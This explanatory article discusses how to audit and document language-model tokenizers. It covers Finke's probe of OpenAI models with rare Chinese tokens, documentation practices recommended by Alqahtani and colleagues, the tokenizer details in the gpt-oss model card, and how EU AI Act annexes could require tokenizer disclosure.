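Finke's experiment is a rough test of whether the model itself was trained on a given string. If a model can translate a rare single-token string, it was probably trained on that token, because the token's ID doesn't reveal its spelling. Finke asked OpenAI's models about 50 unusual Chinese tokens. They recognized some, including phrases from adult websites, but failed on many others. Recognized tokens tended to have more search results on GitHub, with a correlation of 0.448, but this is weak evidence that GitHub was the source, since such strings may be more common everywhere.

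### What developers should document

Many of these checks would be easier if developers published more about their tokenizers. Alqahtani and colleagues want developers to explain their design decisions, list known limitations and archive the tokenizer so others can reproduce the results. A team that reuses an existing tokenizer should publish the tests that justified the choice.

The paper also recommends reporting the number of tokens per 1,000 characters in each language, the ratios between languages and the estimated effect on training compute. It calls for routine searches for under-trained tokens and other anomalies, and for a plan to detect problems after deployment. Most of these checks work on existing models without retraining. The paper argues for better practice but contains no new experiments, so it doesn't show which of these recommendations would prevent the most failures.

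The gpt-oss model card is a fairly informative example of current practice. OpenAI names the tokenizer, o200k_harmony, and states that it uses byte-pair encoding, has 201,088 tokens and stayed the same through all stages of training. The card also explains how the tokenizer extends an earlier one with special tokens for the chat format. OpenAI has published the tokenizer, so outsiders can run most of the tests described here. But the card's section on the tokenizer doesn't describe the tokenizer's training text or mention under-trained tokens, which Finke had to look for in the weights.

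In the EU, providers of general-purpose models can use the Model Documentation Form from the 2025 Code of Practice to record the information that Annexes XI and XII of the AI Act require. Neither annex mentions the tokenizer, but they require the format of inputs and outputs and the main design choices and the reasons for them, so a provider could describe the tokenizer there. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires, where applicable, a description of how the software components fit together, which is the most natural place to cover the tokenizer.

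Annex XII gives context window length as an example of a maximum input size. Providers usually state this length in tokens, so a customer can't work out how much text will fit without knowing the tokenizer. Regulators could fix this by asking for the tokenizer's name, version and file hashes alongside the length.
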